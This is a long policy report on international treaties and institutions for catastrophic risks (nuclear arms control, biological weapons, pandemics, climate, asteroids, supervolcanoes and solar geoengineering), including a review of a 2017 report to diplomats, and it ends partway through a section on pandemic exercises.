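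According to some former participants, Soviet officials assumed that the United States was also cheating. Inspections might have eased that fear, or at least made cheating harder to hide, but they could also have failed. UN inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War had far greater powers than any ordinary treaty grants, and it still took them four years to make the government admit it had produced biological weapons.

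Few states are known to have broken the ban on biological weapons, but without inspections nobody can say how many have kept it, and one of its founding members ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Together First's *How to save the world* (2019), which draws ten lessons from past attempts to reform global governance, describes compliance with the ban as "remarkably high", a claim this history makes hard to accept. The former UN official Sam Daws wrote the report with money from the Global Challenges Foundation.

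The Soviet case probably carries over most directly to new technologies, because small teams can do dangerous biological work in ordinary buildings with equipment that also has peaceful uses. The accident at Sverdlovsk was also a warning that came without a global catastrophe, but governments could learn little from it at the time because the Soviet Union lied about the cause.

### The search for large asteroids

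In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across within ten years. In 2011 it announced that astronomers had found more than 90%, about three years late. Congress had meanwhile set a harder target of finding 90% of those more than 140 metres across by 2020, but by then NASA had found fewer than half of the asteroids that size.

Astronomers estimate how many large asteroids remain undiscovered by checking how many of the ones a telescope picks up are already in the catalogue. If 95 of every 100 are, the catalogue is roughly 95% complete. This estimate is somewhat too high if the missing asteroids are faint or have orbits that make them hard to see, because every telescope tends to miss them.

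So far, astronomers know of no asteroid of this size that threatens the Earth in the next century, so most of the remaining danger from large asteroids comes from the few they have yet to find. The search does not itself make any asteroid less likely to hit the Earth, and if astronomers did find one on a collision course, somebody would still have to deflect it.

International cooperation played a modest part in the search for dangerous asteroids. Observatories around the world send their measurements to a shared centre in Massachusetts, but the United States paid for most of the search, which cost only about $4 million a year until around 2009. The search is weak evidence about cooperation between rivals, since no country wants to hide an asteroid.

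### Nuclear reductions

The United States and the Soviet Union had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads between them in 1986. The United States and Russia now have roughly 10,000, counting those awaiting dismantlement. Several treaties accompanied this reduction. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 removed a whole class of missiles and let inspectors watch as the two sides destroyed 2,692 of them. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, limited long-range missiles and bombers and the warheads attributed to them.

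It is much harder to say how far the treaties caused the fall in total warheads. The American stockpile peaked in 1967 and had shrunk by about a quarter before any treaty required reductions. It then halved between 1990 and 1994, from about 21,000 to 11,000, although START I did not come into force until December 1994. Many of these warheads were short-range weapons that the treaty didn't cover. In 1991, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew thousands of them through matching public pledges, without a treaty or inspections. The Cold War was ending, the Soviet economy was collapsing, and both armies had more weapons than they could use.

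Even so, we can't conclude that the treaties did nothing, because we can't observe how the 1990s would have gone without them. Hoffman and colleagues found the largest effects around signing, and governments that had just agreed on inspections may have found it easier to trust an informal pledge. Inspections also gave each side years of reliable information about the other's forces.

It is also hard to tell how much the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Together First notes that experts at the time expected about 50 nuclear-armed states by now, and there are nine. The treaty deserves some of the credit, but so do American security guarantees, the cost of a bomb and pressure from the superpowers. The forecast may also have been poor.

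Cutting warheads by 80% does not necessarily cut the danger by 80%. If the models described earlier are right that 4,000 weapons could cause a severe nuclear winter, the remaining arsenals are more than large enough to cause one. The probability of war depends on other things, including how quickly leaders must decide and whether they trust their warning systems. Deterrence between these two countries has never broken down into nuclear war, so there is no clear record of failure to learn from, and the long peace could reflect either good policy or luck.

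### Do states act only after a shock?

People who work on catastrophic risks often say that governments will not act until something terrible happens. Some agreements fit this well. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned most nuclear tests less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted two conventions, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and one on help after them.

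In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, the framework for the Montreal Protocol. British scientists published their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole two months later. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the hole had little influence on the talks in Montreal because nobody could yet explain it. He may have underestimated its effect on the public, but the talks had begun without it, and the United States had already restricted CFCs in spray cans in 1978.

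Some efforts to reduce such dangers began without a sudden shock. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any state had stationed them there. No sudden outbreak prompted the intensified smallpox campaign. NASA's annual budget for finding asteroids rose from $4 million to about $20 million between 2009 and 2012. In 2013, a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people. The budget then doubled by 2014, and the meteor may well have contributed, but the increase had already begun.

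Shocks often fail to produce agreements. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki led to the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, and then to an arms race. A fair test of the claim that shocks lead to agreements would list shocks and count how many led to one. Starting from the agreements is misleading, since wars, accidents and epidemics are so common that almost any treaty comes soon after one.

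States seem able to act early when this requires little sacrifice. No state had to give up orbiting nuclear weapons when the Outer Space Treaty banned them in 1967, and the asteroid search was cheap. States much more rarely accept large sacrifices before a disaster. This is a worrying sign for early limits on a profitable technology, although the ozone case suggests that good substitutes can make limits less expensive.

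For existential risks, the only useful shocks would be smaller accidents and near misses. Daws borrows the economist Milton Friedman's idea that people in a crisis take up whatever proposals are already available. He therefore wants institutions to develop plans and build analytical capacity in advance. He writes that member states have been reluctant to pay the UN for such work, partly because it produces nothing immediate to show taxpayers and partly because a well-informed secretariat could criticise them.

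### Ten lessons from attempts at reform

Daws's main lesson is that progress stalls over money, priorities and conflicting interests, rather than a lack of good ideas. Governments already have agreed plans for most of the dangers he considers, which include climate change, pandemics and weapons of mass destruction. This fits smallpox, where the WHO had a goal for eight years before it had an adequate budget. It fits new technologies less well because, as Daws says, they have no comprehensive framework.

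Several other lessons follow from the lack of a central authority that could carry out a grand design. Reformers should specify who will carry out each proposal and who will pay for it. He thinks they should build on existing agreements until at least 2030, because any replacement negotiated in the current political climate would probably win less support. They should also look for relevant work that diplomats do not label as catastrophic risk, and should not assume that a risk is neglected because the label is missing. Studies of high-level UN panels suggest that campaigning for a panel's recommendations takes at least as long as the panel's own work, so publishing a report is at best the halfway point.

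These are the judgements of an experienced insider, and Daws did not test them against a systematic sample of successes and failures. Some of his evidence is weak. His last lesson is that coalitions of campaigners and sympathetic governments can create political will. He says that the Make Poverty History campaign helped to incubate the Millennium Development Goals, but the goals date from 2000 and 2001 and the campaign began in 2005. The 1997 treaty against landmines is a better example, because campaigners did help to secure it quickly. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave. A landmine ban can still save many people without the major military powers, but a similar ban would do much less about a weapon that only those powers could build.

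Daws also values the legitimacy that comes from including every state, but Hoffman and colleagues found signs that treaties negotiated by smaller groups worked better. Poirier suggested to Nautilus that small groups may already be like-minded, so their success may not transfer to larger ones. The Montreal Protocol offers one way to reconcile the two views. About two dozen governments, including those of the main producers, signed it at first, and the trade restrictions and the fund then gave the rest a reason to join.

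## What do today's treaties and institutions cover?

Rhodes and Kemp's 2019 map, reprinted in 2024, is the fullest survey of the international arrangements for catastrophic risks. For each of eight hazards, they looked for binding agreements, international organisations, non-binding declarations, and the networks of scientists, campaigners and companies that do much of the work where governments do little. They listed what these arrangements covered and left out. They did the same for inequality and ecological collapse, two conditions that could make any disaster worse.

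Rhodes and Kemp call the arrangements for each hazard a regime complex, a set of separate treaties and bodies that deal with the same international problem without one authority over them. For disease, the WHO deals with human health, a second organisation with animal health and a third with food and crops, while the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons. A virus that escaped from a laboratory and spread through livestock to people could concern all four. The three health bodies run a joint early-warning system, but each has its own members, rules and budget.

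The map shows weak enforcement, no central body, and very uneven coverage. Nuclear weapons and climate change have the most law, while advanced AI and solar geoengineering have almost none written for them. A hazard with many rules may still be badly managed. Rhodes and Kemp count climate change among the best-covered hazards but conclude that its institutions have failed to turn the world away from dangerous warming. Their map records which rules exist but does not measure how much danger they remove. They also could not assess how far intelligence agencies share information about new threats.

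The map predates COVID-19 and the end of the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia. By late 2026 the position was as follows:

| Danger | Main binding rules | Who is outside | Checks on compliance | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Non-Proliferation Treaty; prohibition treaty | Four nuclear-armed states; all nine | Inspectors, but only in states without the weapons | No limits on the largest arsenals |
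| Biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention | Israel, Egypt, Syria and a few others | Yearly reports by states, many of them missing | No inspectors |
| Pandemics | International Health Regulations | The US rejects the latest amendments | Mostly states' own reports | The Pandemic Agreement is not yet open for signature |
| Extreme climate change | Paris Agreement | US, Iran, Libya, Yemen | Expert review of national reports | No plan for sudden, irreversible change |
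| Asteroids | None written for them | – | – | Nobody has a duty to deflect one |
| Supervolcanoes | None | – | – | No global body, no common alert scale |
| Unknown risks | None | – | – | No shared system for spotting them |

### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the same five that can veto Security Council decisions, and bars all other members from having nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects these other members to check that they don't divert nuclear material to bombs, and it can report violations to the Security Council. The five must pursue disarmament talks in good faith, but they have no deadline and no inspector counts their warheads. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. Any member can leave on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

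The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans its members from making, possessing or hosting nuclear weapons. More than 70 states have joined, but none of them has nuclear weapons, so the treaty has not yet required any state to give up a warhead. Rhodes and Kemp recommend pressing the nuclear states to comply with the ban, as long as disarmament does not destabilize deterrence.

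A third treaty, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, has never come into force because all 44 states listed in it must ratify it first. The United States and China have not done so, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring stations already operate and would probably detect any sizeable explosion, though very small tests are harder to detect. The United States has accused China of testing in secret.

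New START, a treaty signed in 2010, also limited the two largest nuclear arsenals until it expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Neither country now has a binding limit, for the first time in more than half a century. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), President Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too, and President Donald Trump ignored the offer.

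The loss was smaller than it sounds, because much of the treaty had already stopped working. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, and Russia stopped the required exchanges of data in 2023. Both sides said they still kept to the treaty's warhead limit. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) puts each side's deployed long-range warheads at about 1,700. That is above the limit but does not prove a violation, since the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. In February the legal limit itself ended, along with a promise not to interfere with the satellites each side uses to watch the other. Each country could now add warheads to its existing missiles, and would have to judge from a distance whether its rival was doing the same.

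The main obstacle to a replacement is disagreement about which countries it should include. American officials want limits to cover Russia's short-range weapons and also China, whose arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to over 600. Russia replies that in that case Britain and France should be included too. China, which has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, has refused to take part. In February the Kremlin said that the United States and Russia both saw the need for talks as soon as possible. In late September its spokesman was still complaining that they had not begun (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

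On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They also repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The five recognised nuclear powers had endorsed the same sentence in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, so it is a poor guide to how they will behave. The leaders set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

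China has long insisted that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement at Shenzhen did not repeat this condition. The omission may matter more than the declaration if it signals a change of policy, but it could also mean nothing. The last formal American–Chinese meeting on nuclear arms control took place in November 2023, and China declined to follow it up because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

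All these agreements are meant to prevent nuclear war. Rhodes and Kemp found very little that would help the survivors of one. It is unclear whether anyone could scale up the two accident conventions adopted after Chernobyl for a war, let alone for several years of failed harvests.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons, or helping anyone else do so. A background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), counts 189 member states. Egypt, Somalia and Syria have signed without ratifying, and Israel and Djibouti have done neither.

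The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, just as in Soviet times, and negotiations to add a verification system collapsed in the early 2000s. Members have instead agreed to report each year on their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine factories and unusual outbreaks, but nobody has the job of checking whether the reports are true. The most reports submitted in one year is 113, and about two in five members sent nothing that year.

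In 2019 Rhodes and Kemp contrasted the three staff of the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit with about 500 at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Members have since agreed to pay for a fourth. The chemical weapons body is large mainly because it carries out the routine inspections its treaty provides for. The biological unit organises meetings, collects yearly reports and encourages states to join. Under its current mandate it would have no right to enter a laboratory, however many staff it had.

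The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged attack with biological or chemical weapons at the request of any member state, without a vote in the Security Council. He has no permanent inspectors for this and relies on experts and laboratories that governments nominate. The UN's disarmament office was updating its lists of these experts and laboratories in 2026, and in June it held online briefings for people on the lists (UNODA, 2026). The mechanism covers only the use of weapons, so it would not have applied to a programme like Biopreparat, which made weapons and hid them.

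In 2022 members set up a working group to strengthen the convention and put verification back on the agenda after a 21-year deadlock. The group decides by consensus. It was meant to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, but CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) records that the group closed its December session without a final report. Members then added a session in February 2026.

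By the end of the August 2026 session they had settled most of the draft. Its main proposals include a mechanism to review new science and another to help members with peaceful biology. The hardest remaining dispute is over exports. Some states want easier access to biological materials and know-how, while others want to keep the right to refuse transfers that could help a weapons programme, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) from NTI, a Washington non-profit. Each side can cite the convention, which forbids helping anyone to make weapons but also requires members to share biology for peaceful purposes.

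Even if the talks succeeded completely, the convention would have no inspections for some time. The August compromise on verification concerned what future discussions of verification might cover, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the whole process risked "imploding". Some individual delegates were already wondering whether a different forum would work better. Richard Guthrie, who wrote the CBW Events report, suggests the Geneva Protocol as an alternative, though it bans only the use of such weapons.

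The working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention had one five-day session left, which UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* dates to 7–11 December 2026. Members will take up the results at a review conference in 2027.

### Pandemics

The main law on unintended outbreaks is the International Health Regulations of 2005, which bind almost every state. A government must tell the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that might become an international emergency, and must maintain the laboratories and trained staff needed to detect one. Checks on compliance rely mostly on states' own annual reports. Outside evaluations are voluntary, and states face no penalty for failing to comply.

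WHO members amended the International Health Regulations in 2024. The changes include a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency", and they took effect for most states in September 2025. The United States rejected them. Its withdrawal from the WHO took effect in January 2026, and the organisation lost its largest traditional funder. A government can stay bound by the regulations without belonging to the WHO.

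A duty to prepare also doesn't ensure that a country is prepared. Rhodes and Kemp cite the 2019 Global Health Security Index, which found no country fully ready for a pandemic. That was correct, but the index ranked the United States and Britain first and second, and both then had high death rates from COVID-19. An index that counts plans and laboratories may be a poor guide to how a government will act.

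COVID-19 led to a new treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which members adopted in May 2025. It is not yet in force and no state can sign it, because members postponed the hardest part to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. The annex is meant to have countries where a new disease appears quickly share samples and genetic data in exchange for some of the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them.

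Either side can lose out without such a deal. In 2006 and 2007, the international system for sharing influenza samples broke down after Indonesia objected that companies in rich countries were using its samples to make vaccines it could not afford. The WHO responded with a framework that ties the sharing of pandemic influenza viruses to supplies of vaccines and treatments. The annex would extend this to other pathogens.

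Under the main agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of what they make during a pandemic emergency, at least half free and the rest at affordable prices. The annex must specify which manufacturers count as participants and what they must sign. The African Group has proposed that states or regions keep control of samples and data. A company would then need one contract with the country or regional hub for access and another with the WHO on sharing the benefits. UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou considered for WHO group co-chair post* reports that Indonesia, speaking for a group of countries from several regions, said they did not want to depend on charity in the next pandemic.

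The annex was due in May 2026. WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026) reported progress after an eighth round of talks in September, but a ninth round in November also ended without agreement. Three more rounds are planned for January to March, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, and the new deadline is May 2027. Once the annex is adopted, the agreement will still need 60 ratifications to take effect.

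The agreement's text rules out WHO control of national health policy, which some opponents fear. Even Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the treaty, acknowledges in *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) that nothing in it allows the WHO to impose lockdowns or vaccination. A better criticism is that the annex would do little about how the worst outbreaks start. It should speed up vaccines once someone identifies a new pathogen, but it would not stop anyone from engineering one, and most international standards on laboratory safety are guidance that governments may ignore.

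### Extreme climate change

The Paris Agreement of 2015 commits its members to holding warming well below 2 °C and trying to limit it to 1.5 °C. Each member must submit a plan every five years and report on its emissions, but a state that misses its own target does not violate the agreement. Experts review the reports, and a compliance committee can offer help but cannot impose penalties.

The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026 and has announced that it will also leave the agreement's parent convention of 1992. Iran, Libya and Yemen signed the agreement but never ratified it. These states may still have some obligations, because the International Court of Justice concluded in a 2025 advisory opinion that all states have a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the climate, whether or not they belong to the climate treaties. The opinion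 is not itself binding, and the court cannot enforce it.

Rhodes and Kemp's sharpest criticism is that these institutions plan for average outcomes and neglect unlikely but very severe warming. In the studies they cite, the most likely warming by 2100 is roughly 2.6–3.5 °C, and the range reaches 4.9 °C. The UN Environment Programme's 2025 estimate for existing policies was 2.8 °C, so the central forecast has improved a little at most. That forecast still leaves a small chance of much greater warming, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases.

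The agreement comes closest to addressing the worst cases in its article on loss and damage, which lists early warning, emergency preparedness and "irreversible and permanent" losses as areas where states might cooperate. The article does not define a tipping point, which is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, keeps changing even if warming stops. It also does not commit states to cutting emissions faster if scientists see one approaching. Rhodes and Kemp suggest separate "tail-risk treaties" to do this. The experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg suggest one difficulty, which is that states would have to agree on where the threshold lay, and scientists can seldom locate one precisely.

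The Paris Agreement also never mentions fossil fuels. In 2023 its parties called for "transitioning away" from them, but their decision set no limit on extraction.

### Asteroids

No treaty requires anyone to look for asteroids or deflect them. Two voluntary groups do most of the coordination under the UN's committee on outer space. The International Asteroid Warning Network links observatories that track asteroids, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings together space agencies that could send a spacecraft. Under agreed thresholds, the network issues a warning when an object more than 10 metres across has over a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. The agencies start to consider missions if the object is also larger than 50 metres and could arrive within 50 years.

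Asteroid 2024 YR4 was the first to pass both thresholds. Astronomers discovered the asteroid, which is about 60 metres across, in December 2024. In late January 2025 the chance of an impact in December 2032 rose above 1%, and the network issued its warning. The space agencies met in Vienna a few days later and judged it too early to recommend a mission. The estimated chance of impact peaked at about 3% on 18 February, and within a week new observations had nearly ruled one out.

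It is normal for an asteroid's estimated chance of hitting the Earth to rise and then collapse. At first astronomers know only that the asteroid will pass somewhere within a wide band of space. If the band is a hundred times as wide as the Earth and every position in it is equally likely, the chance of a hit is about 1%. Better measurements might narrow the band to a third of that width with the Earth still inside it, which raises the chance to 3%. When further measurements narrow the band again, the Earth usually falls outside it and the chance drops to almost zero.

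The system worked as its members had designed it to, and the public could follow the changing estimates. But 2024 YR4 was capable of destroying a city, not a civilisation, and the danger passed before anyone had to decide on a mission. Neither group can order or fund a mission, so if the odds had kept rising, governments would have had to settle questions of launch and liability themselves.

Rhodes and Kemp also ask what would happen if a major partner withdrew, since the network depends heavily on NASA. They are also concerned that nearly all the cooperation is about finding and deflecting asteroids, with little planning for the cold and failed harvests that would follow a large impact.

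### Supervolcanoes and unknown risks

International arrangements for very large volcanic eruptions are much weaker than those for asteroids, although such eruptions are far more common than globally catastrophic impacts. Rhodes and Kemp estimate that the eruptions happen about once every 17,000 years and the impacts once every several hundred thousand. Nobody can prevent an eruption, so the useful measures are warning, food reserves and emergency planning.

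An association of volcanologists connects 80 observatories in 33 countries. Nine regional centres warn airlines about ash, and American scientists help other countries during volcanic crises. But no global organisation is responsible for volcanic risk, countries use different alert levels, and some dangerous volcanoes have too few instruments. Volcanologists also share data less routinely than astronomers do. In 2019 contributors to the main database of volcanic unrest could keep new measurements private for two years, which would be too late to help anyone forecast an imminent eruption.

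Rhodes and Kemp think general preparedness is the best protection against risks that nobody has yet identified, because the same measure can help in many disasters. A food reserve, for example, would be useful after a volcanic winter, an asteroid impact or a nuclear war, even if its planners had none of these in mind. They also want governments and scientific academies to pool their work on emerging threats, since most of that work stays within one country or profession. Some existing systems could help by accident. A hospital that reported a cluster of strange illnesses might alert the WHO to a new danger before anyone knew the cause.

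## What did the 2017 report to diplomats recommend, and what came of it?

In 2017, Sebastian Farquhar and five colleagues wrote *Existential Risk* for the Global Priorities Project, with Finnish funding. The first half of the report covers the dangers and why governments underinvest in preventing them, and the second half covers what diplomats could do. Its recommendations include ones on solar geoengineering and engineered pandemics, which had few international rules of their own at the time.

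### From 107 ideas to three

Farquhar's team collected 107 ideas from its own brainstorming, a workshop in Oxford in February 2016 and a joint session of Oxford and Cambridge researchers that June. It removed duplicates and ideas that were too vague to act on, that only one particular body could pursue, or that were of little concern to the international community. Team members then separately scored the remaining ideas in random order, considering how hard each would be to carry out, how much good it would do, and how many resources already went towards it.

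The 15 ideas with the best totals went forward, along with two that had missed the cut but represented types of idea the list would otherwise have lacked. The team studied these 17 more closely and kept six, then consulted specialists and kept three. It gave short reasons for dropping the others:

| Idea | Stage reached | Reason for dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| International agreements on stockpiles of essentials | Last 17 | Sharing them fairly in a catastrophe might be difficult, and large stocks might not be worth the cost |
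| A forecasting body, inside or outside the UN | Last 17 | A general existential risk organisation could decide for itself how much forecasting to do |
| A prize for cheap virus surveillance | Last 17 | The field had enough money that more would achieve little |
| Protection for responsible whistleblowers | Last 17 | Hard to do responsibly while building on the existing system |
| An agreement among publishers to withhold dangerous research | Last 6 | Export controls and better screening before funding might make it unnecessary |
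| Much more money for research | Last 6 | "Workshop feedback", with no details |

The team said it had not analysed the discarded ideas enough to know whether they were good. Its view of virus surveillance looks doubtful after COVID-19. The decision on research funding is the hardest to understand, because the report repeatedly calls for more research.

The selection was also less orderly than it looks from the numbers, because the first-round scores applied to somewhat different proposals from the ones the team finally made. The recommendation on solar geoengineering began as a treaty that would commit states to decisive action if warming became extreme, and the team changed the subject of the proposal halfway through without explaining why. The recommendation to build international attention combined four of the 17 ideas. The team published neither the scores nor the weight it gave each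 criterion, so readers can't check how close the other ideas came to being chosen.

None of the 17 ideas dealt specifically with nuclear weapons or AI, though the report discusses both as leading dangers. The report scored ideas on the resources their field already had, which counts against a crowded field like arms control and may explain the lack of nuclear proposals. This can't explain the omission of AI, because there was hardly any diplomacy on AI in 2016.

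Farquhar's team acknowledged that other groups would probably have produced a different list, and that properly judging each proposal might require expertise in both existential risk and the field concerned. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that helped run the project, gave further reasons for caution in its account of the February workshop. The twenty participants came from five rich Western countries. They produced more than 140 ideas, more than the report counts from all its sources combined, and the lists from different groups barely overlapped. Participants tended to prefer building capacity to direct measures such as storing six months of food, which the institute acknowledged might reflect their expertise.

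### Five ways to build attention

The third recommendation was to get diplomats and international organisations to take existential risk seriously as a subject in its own right. The team suggested five routes:

- The UN General Assembly could adopt a declaration that names the possibility of human extinction. It would change little directly, but governments could cite it in later negotiations, and drafting it would teach diplomats about the subject.
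- Universities, governments or UN bodies could write further reports. The team warned that many reports end up gathering dust.
- Colleges that train diplomats and security officials could add a one-day course. The team had already taught a session at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy.
- Future generations could have political representatives, such as a UN high commissioner or a national body like the Finnish parliament's committee for the future.
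- The UN could set up an office for existential risk, perhaps starting as a small team within its disaster-reduction agency.

The team saw a danger in the last two routes. If the new office had little money, power or access to secret information, other departments could ignore its advice. They might also stop thinking about the future because it was now someone else's job, so the subject could get less attention than before. The team found little evidence on how well such bodies work, and thought all five routes could succeed without reducing the risk at all. The UN has since tried some of them, notably with a Declaration on Future Generations in 2024.

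### Solar geoengineering

Farquhar's team wanted diplomats to work towards rules for research on SRM. It expected governments to face strong pressure to use SRM once warming became costly, because it knew of no other quick and cheap way to lower global temperatures. Rejecting the technology too early might then be as dangerous as using it too early. Computer modelling needed no special law, but a field test that might harm another country could need international oversight.

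The team pointed to existing proposals for the content of the rules, chiefly the five Oxford Principles. These are to regulate geoengineering as a public good, involve the public in decisions, publish research openly, have independent experts assess the effects, and agree on rules before deployment. The team took no position on whether states should already negotiate rules for deployment. Rules written too early may not fit the technology, but if states wait, some may want to use SRM before any rules exist.

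International rules have barely advanced since then. In 2019 Switzerland asked the UN Environment Assembly, where all UN members discuss environmental policy, to assess the science and possible governance of geoengineering. The United States and Saudi Arabia blocked the request, according to *Countries failed to agree first steps on solar geoengineering at the UN*. In 2024 Switzerland led a proposal for an expert group on SRM, but its sponsors withdrew it when members could not agree, as Alia Hassan of the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering reported. Nobody submitted a draft at the next assembly, in December 2025. *UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM* (Hassan and Thompson, 2025) describes only talk in hallways and side events.

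Legal Planet's *The global conversation about solar geoengineering just changed* (2024) links American resistance to great powers' wish to keep their freedom of action. But by 2024 African governments and several others were also pressing, from the opposite direction, for the assembly to endorse not using SRM. Njagi (2024), in *Solar geoengineering rejected at 6th UN Environment Assembly*, mistakenly described the 2024 draft as pushing for the adoption of SRM, when it would have created a group to study it. The team had hoped that greater diplomatic attention would lead to rules, but it seems to have brought more governments with firm and incompatible positions into the talks.

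Researchers have also struggled to carry out experiments in public. In 2021 Harvard scientists called off a balloon flight in northern Sweden after representatives of the Indigenous Saami people and environmental groups objected, although the flight would only have tested equipment. In 2024 the city of Alameda, California, stopped a University of Washington team from spraying sea salt off the deck of a retired aircraft carrier. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* observes that experiments the public knew about met resistance while less visible ones went ahead. That gives scientists a reason to keep quiet about their plans, the opposite of what the Oxford Principles intend.

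Private companies have moved faster than governments. *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification* (Erbach, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes two. Make Sunsets, an American company, sells "cooling credits" for releasing sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, in amounts too small to affect the climate. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American start-up, has raised $75 million to develop its own reflective particles and the technology to spray them and monitor the results. It plans to sell patented technology to governments, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *From moratorium to mandate*. A commercial stake in deployment is hard to reconcile with the first Oxford Principle, though Stardust has published its own principles on safety and control.

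Research funding has grown considerably. Farquhar's team cited an estimate of $11 million a year in 2013. The UN Environment Programme's *Solar Radiation Modification* puts the total for 2020–2024 at over $110 million, or about $22 million a year. In 2025, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed a further £56.8 million to 21 projects, and the work it will support includes five small outdoor experiments. *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, from the British Parliament's science office (POST), reports that the agency planned these experiments under its own internal rules. Experts the office consulted were concerned that no binding international framework deals specifically with such research, though existing regulations can apply to particular activities, places or substances. A voluntary international platform is in preparation.

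Some opponents want no such research programme at all. Since 2022 hundreds of academics have signed a call for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, under which governments would refuse public funding, patents, outdoor experiments and deployment. This conflicts with the 2017 recommendation, which was meant to let low-risk research proceed. In November 2026 the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* reported researchers' argument that international law already weighs against SRM. EU governments took a middle position in April 2026, calling for a moratorium on deployment and for international talks that would cover rules for research.

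Scientists also disagree about whether the existing evidence is good enough. UNEP's May 2026 working paper found that current knowledge does not support SRM as a viable response to climate change, as reproduced in de Richter's forum post *UNEP* (2026). *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026) reports that David Keith, a physicist whom the 2017 report thanks for his advice, told the panel in September that 25 years of research had found no "showstoppers". He thought the world needed trusted assessment of the existing science much more than new science. An expert group like the one Switzerland proposed could have attempted such an assessment.

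The field has at least become more open about its disagreements. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes an October meeting in Reykjavik of more than 250 people, who remained deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) gives European policymakers four scenarios set in 2036 for testing possible rules. Such planning is useful, but it doesn't require governments to agree to anything.

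### Exercises for engineered pandemics

Second, Farquhar's team recommended international plans for a very severe engineered pandemic, and exercises to test them that would bring together health and security bodies, including the WHO, Interpol and members of the Biological Weapons Convention. Most existing plans dealt with natural outbreaks, and most were national or regional. Those that covered attacks generally assumed a known germ such as plague or smallpox.

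Ordinary plans could fail against an engineered germ. Standard drugs and vaccines might not work against it. An attacker could release it in several cities at once, so nobody could confine it to one region. Governments would also need to know whether it came from an attack or a laboratory accident, because the right response would depend on the cause.

The team suggested starting with a tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through what they would do at each stage. Groups whose members already trust each other, such as the EU, could go first, since participants might have to reveal weaknesses in their defences. As evidence that exercises can change policy, the team cited a smallpox simulation in the United States that helped persuade the government to buy enough vaccine for every citizen in 2002.

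Several large exercises have taken place since the report:

| Exercise | Organiser | Imaginary germ | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clade X, 2018 | Johns Hopkins University | An engineered virus released by terrorists | Mostly former US officials, playing a president's advisers |
| Munich exercise, 2021 | NTI and the Munich Security Conference | An engineered strain of monkeypox released by terrorists | 19 senior figures from health, industry, security and philanthropy, from four continents |
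| Exercise Polaris, April 2025 | WHO | An ancient pox virus | Health officials from 15 countries |
| Exercise Polaris II, December 2025 | WHO | A new bacterium | Health officials from 26 countries |

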